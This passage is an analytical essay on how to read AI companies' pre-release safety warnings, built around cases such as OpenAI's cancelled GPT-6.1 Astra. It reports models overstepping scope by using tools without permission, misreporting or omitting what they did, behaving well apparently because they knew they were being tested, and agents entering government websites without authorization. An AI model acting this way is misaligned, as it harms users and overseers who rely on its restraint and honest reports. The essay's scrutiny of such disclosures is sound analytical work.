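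A warning's details are probably the best guide to its function, because details that help one audience are often useless to the others. The name of a vulnerable program helps the people who maintain it, a price helps a buyer, and the conditions for a joint pause help a rival. But even the right audience may be unable to use the information. Apple, one of the Mythos partners, has limited submissions to its bug-reporting program because it was struggling with the volume, according to MacRumors (2026).

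An admitted defect usually costs sales, but it can also earn trust, so it may serve the company's reputation as well as inform regulators.

Checking whether a company kept its promises takes the longest. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no criteria, using what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public document, so a company could improve its score by publishing more about what it already did.

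The table gives the answer expected if a warning mainly served each function. It groups security teams and software maintainers with regulators, since all of them can reduce a danger, and it groups investors with buyers. The last column marks the functions that share an expected answer.

| Question | Informing regulators | Attracting buyers | Influencing rivals | Protecting reputation | Same answer |
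|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior written rule? | Yes | No; timing follows product launches | No; timing follows rivals' moves | No; timing follows bad news | Buyers, rivals, reputation |
| What did it give up? | Whatever the safeguards cost, visible or not | Little | Something visible, such as a delay | Something visible, such as a delay | Rivals, reputation |
| Could an outsider refute it? | Yes, before release | Yes, but only after buying | Hardly; proof could reveal methods | Hardly; vague wording is safer | Rivals, reputation |
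| Who heard first? | Officials or maintainers, in private | Selected customers | The press | The press | Rivals, reputation |
| Who can act on the details? | People who can reduce the danger | People deciding what to buy | Other labs | Nobody in particular | None |
| Worse as well as stronger? | Yes, if the tests found faults | No | No | Yes, if the fault is forgivable | Regulators and reputation; buyers and rivals |
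| Did the measures follow? | Yes, with evidence officials can inspect | Those that customers use | Only if rivals match them | Yes, while the press is watching | Regulators and reputation, at first |

For four of the seven questions, the expected answer is the same whether a warning serves to influence rivals or to protect reputation. These two functions are therefore the hardest pair to tell apart with the questions, and separating them depends mainly on the details of the announcement and any admitted faults.

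### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful contrast because the company described a defect. The announcement wasn't strictly a pre-release warning, since it concerned the model's behavior rather than a dangerous capability.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) broke the news in the Wall Street Journal on the evening of September 28. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but its researchers raised concerns during internal tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse in two areas than GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for 25 days.

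One problem was with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". GPT-6.1 Astra would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe. The other problem was that the model didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. These faults are worse together than either is alone. If an agent asked to tidy a folder also deletes files elsewhere, the user can restore them, but may not know to do so if the agent reports that it touched nothing else.

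OpenAI gave outsiders little information for judging the severity. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* noted that the Journal's report didn't name the two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse.

The announcement also contained good news about the model, which Zeff reported was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when the model meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Overstepping is therefore partly too much of the persistence that customers want from an agent. A buyer could see it as a sign that the model is powerful, though misreporting is much harder to see that way.

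Admitting to misaligned behavior also undercut OpenAI's sales pitch. On its sales page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had called the model its "most aligned" yet and reported that it produced unintended outcomes 74.7 percent less often than Claude Fable 5.1 in a computer-use test. Customers who bought Astra for its restraint now knew that the next version might be less restrained.

On the other hand, holding back GPT-6.1 implied, questionably, that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, had met the standard. After Astra's launch in September, the AI publication Transformer had pointed out that the model was remarkably aware of being tested, which raised the concern that it was behaving well in order to pass. On the day of the cancellation, AISI published its finding that Astra made more unsanctioned attacks in simulations than its predecessors.

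### Why the timing is hard to interpret

The news of the failed model came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference for software developers. In *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, the developer Reece (2026) presumed from OpenAI's quotes in the Journal that the company had coordinated the story so that nobody would expect GPT-6.1 at the conference. People would probably have been more disappointed to learn of the delay at the event itself.

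On the same day as the conference, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson were due to meet executives from leading AI companies. Brockman was expected to attend for OpenAI, according to The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*. CBS News reported that David Sacks had argued that AI companies should manage safety risks themselves. OpenAI could now offer itself as an example.

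Investors were also an audience that week. On September 30, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public until its AI models are safe* (Raj, 2026).

None of this shows that OpenAI picked the date for effect. It had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, so it had to say something about the launch around then. It had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorization. The cancellation followed naturally from that pause, regardless of other events at the time.

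Altman then played down the decision. He told CNBC that the model was slightly worse on some safety evaluations, that OpenAI was being extra cautious, and that there was no big, frightening risk, according to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*. He also said the company had followed the same process before. Jain had told the Journal that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely. The two accounts are compatible, but Jain's would suit a reader worried about safety, while Altman's would suit a customer worried about buying from OpenAI. If Altman is right that such decisions aren't new, outsiders would want to know why OpenAI publicized this one.

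### What the cancellation cost OpenAI

OpenAI lost less than the word "cancelled" suggests, because the next day it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price per token. Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra on a software development test and trailed it by 2.1 points on a computer use test. OpenAI had just withdrawn a model for overstepping, and it promoted GPT-6.1 Sol partly for keeping to explicit limits more reliably than GPT-6 Sol had.

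GPT-6.1 Sol was one of more than 20 products and features at DevDay. Scribner (2026) reported in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* that the main consumer product, an always-on assistant called Dots, ran on the Astra model. OpenAI therefore still had plenty to sell, though it gave up whatever extra revenue a stronger flagship would have brought in.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the replacement model on November 17, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared.

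OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for misreporting its work, then released GPT-6.2 with a related fault. The fault may well have been milder, but OpenAI published no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or OpenAI lowered it.

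### Four cases compared

| Question | Mythos Preview, April 7 | Astra, August 7 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Anthropic's prospectus amendment, November 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior written rule? | No; Anthropic said its policy did not require the decision | In part; the framework required safeguards, not a public warning | Unclear; OpenAI cited a "bar" but no published pass mark | Yes; a policy threshold and securities law |
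| What did it give up? | Nine weeks of general sales, less if it lacked computing power | Some internal work and an earlier release, partly because of the break-in | An October flagship, replaced by November | Little at once; it accepted legal liability for the statement |
| Could an outsider refute it? | Yes; at once for fixed flaws, later for the rest | Hardly, until OpenAI reported a finding on September 1 | Not without access to the model | Hardly; it was an expectation, though a court could examine its basis |
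| Who heard first? | Early customers, then the public through a leak | Officials saw the model in July; they and Axios knew of the warning by August 7 | The Wall Street Journal, as far as is known | Anyone who read the filing |
| Who can act on the details? | Software maintainers and selected partners | Government testers and outside laboratories | Developers planning to use the model | Investors and rival labs |
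| Worse as well as stronger? | Mainly stronger | Mainly stronger | Both | A greater danger, but also a business plan on course |
| Did the measures follow? | Largely; partners got access and reported thousands of flaws | Largely; outside tests and safeguards preceded release | In part; GPT-6.2 overstepped less but still left out obstacles | The statement promised none |

No case fits only one function. The Mythos announcement fits two well. Anthropic told maintainers about flaws they could fix and gave everyone else a way to check its claims later, as one would expect of a warning meant to reduce danger. But no rule triggered the announcement, customers had the model before the public knew it existed, and the announcement made the product look very good. It seems to have informed defenders and attracted buyers at the same time, and doing one doesn't make the other a pretense.

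OpenAI's August 7 warning is harder to classify. Officials already knew about Astra, and the promised tests took place, which fits a warning meant to inform them. However, the public post gave officials little they couldn't have learned privately. The other people it reached were mostly customers, investors, rivals and journalists. When OpenAI published its finding on September 1, it also described Astra as more capable and more efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Fortune (2026). The warning may also have served OpenAI's reputation, since it came so soon after the Hugging Face break-in.

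Of these cases, GPT-6.1 Astra looks least like advertising, because OpenAI admitted that the model could mislead its users. That admission could serve either to inform regulators or to protect OpenAI's reputation, but the other tests lean toward reputation. The press heard first, outsiders couldn't check the claim, and officials got no details they could act on. Still, OpenAI did withhold a product it had planned to sell, so it may have been protecting its reputation by behaving well.

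The prospectus amendment depended most on outside rules. Anthropic had to keep its registration statement accurate, and METR had reported the company's acceleration five days earlier. Omitting the threshold would have been legally risky and easy to notice. The disclosure could still attract investors, but that is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive, because the company had good reason to disclose the threshold whether or not investors liked the news.

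### What the questions cannot show

Even with a full set of answers, a reader learns more about a warning's functions than about the motives behind it. An engineer who wants only to alert the government that a model can break into browsers might write the same opening paragraph as a marketing department, and the engineer's sincere warning can still help sell the product.

Motives are also usually mixed. OpenAI's researchers may have wanted to stop GPT-6.1 because it was unreliable, its executives may have agreed because another incident would have been disastrous, and its press staff may have chosen the day of the announcement. In that case, the company had no single motive for an outsider to identify.

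Adding up the answers would be a mistake because they aren't independent. For example, a rule that requires private notice to officials determines both whether a rule triggered the warning and who heard it first, so treating those answers as separate evidence would count the same rule twice.

The answers will also become less informative as companies learn what readers look for. Suppose 60 percent of warnings that mainly inform regulators admit a defect, but only 10 percent of those that mainly attract buyers do. If a reader initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely, an admission raises the chance that the warning mainly informs regulators to 60 / (60 + 10), or about 86 percent. Suppose companies then notice that readers trust admissions, and they admit a small defect in half of the warnings for buyers that would have had none. Now 55 percent of all warnings that mainly attract buyers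 admit a defect, so an admission raises the chance only to 60 / (60 + 55), or about 52 percent.

A company could game these tests without lying. It could choose to disclose a flattering fault, such as a model that works too persistently. It could write a loose rule in advance and later cite it as the trigger for the warning, or call an official an hour before calling a reporter. Giving up revenue, making a claim that outsiders can refute and carrying out an expensive promise are harder to fake, so tests of those actions should remain more informative. A company can still promise something it already planned to do, however.

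A reader who is sure that all warnings are marketing can also cheat, by explaining a withheld model as artificial scarcity, a released one as a sale and an admitted defect as a show of candor. Writing down the expected answers before looking at a case makes this harder. Mythos and Astra are poor tests of the seven questions, and the next few warnings will be fairer ones, because anyone drawing up such a list in late 2026 would have had those two cases in mind.

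### Which records would help most

The most useful evidence would probably be a dated record of each decision, showing when the test results arrived, when the company reached its conclusion, and when it told officials, customers and journalists. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the date of the decision alone would narrow the explanations. If OpenAI decided on September 27, it had little choice about when to speak, but if it decided two weeks earlier, someone chose to speak on the eve of DevDay. Such a record would contain almost nothing useful to an attacker or a rival, so companies would have little reason to keep it secret once the model was out.

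Outsiders would also need to know about the test failures that companies don't announce. If OpenAI has held back other models after tests, as Altman's comments suggest, a list of them would show whether it publicizes such decisions when the problems are serious or when the publicity is convenient.

On the day of a warning, a company could publish a cryptographic hash of its full test results and pass marks, as Anthropic did for unfixed software flaws. Readers could later use the hash to check whether the company had changed the figures or the standard. This wouldn't prove that the tests were good, so outside testers also need access to the withheld model. Altman supports outside testing but insists that testers honor their confidentiality agreements, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026). If an agreement protected unpatched flaws but let testers publish whether they agreed with the company's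 conclusion, they could refute a claim like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra.

Internal messages between researchers, executives and press staff would be the best evidence of motive, but companies are unlikely to publish them unless a court case such as California's forces them to. Companies could more easily release summary figures for sign-ups and contract negotiations in the days around a warning.
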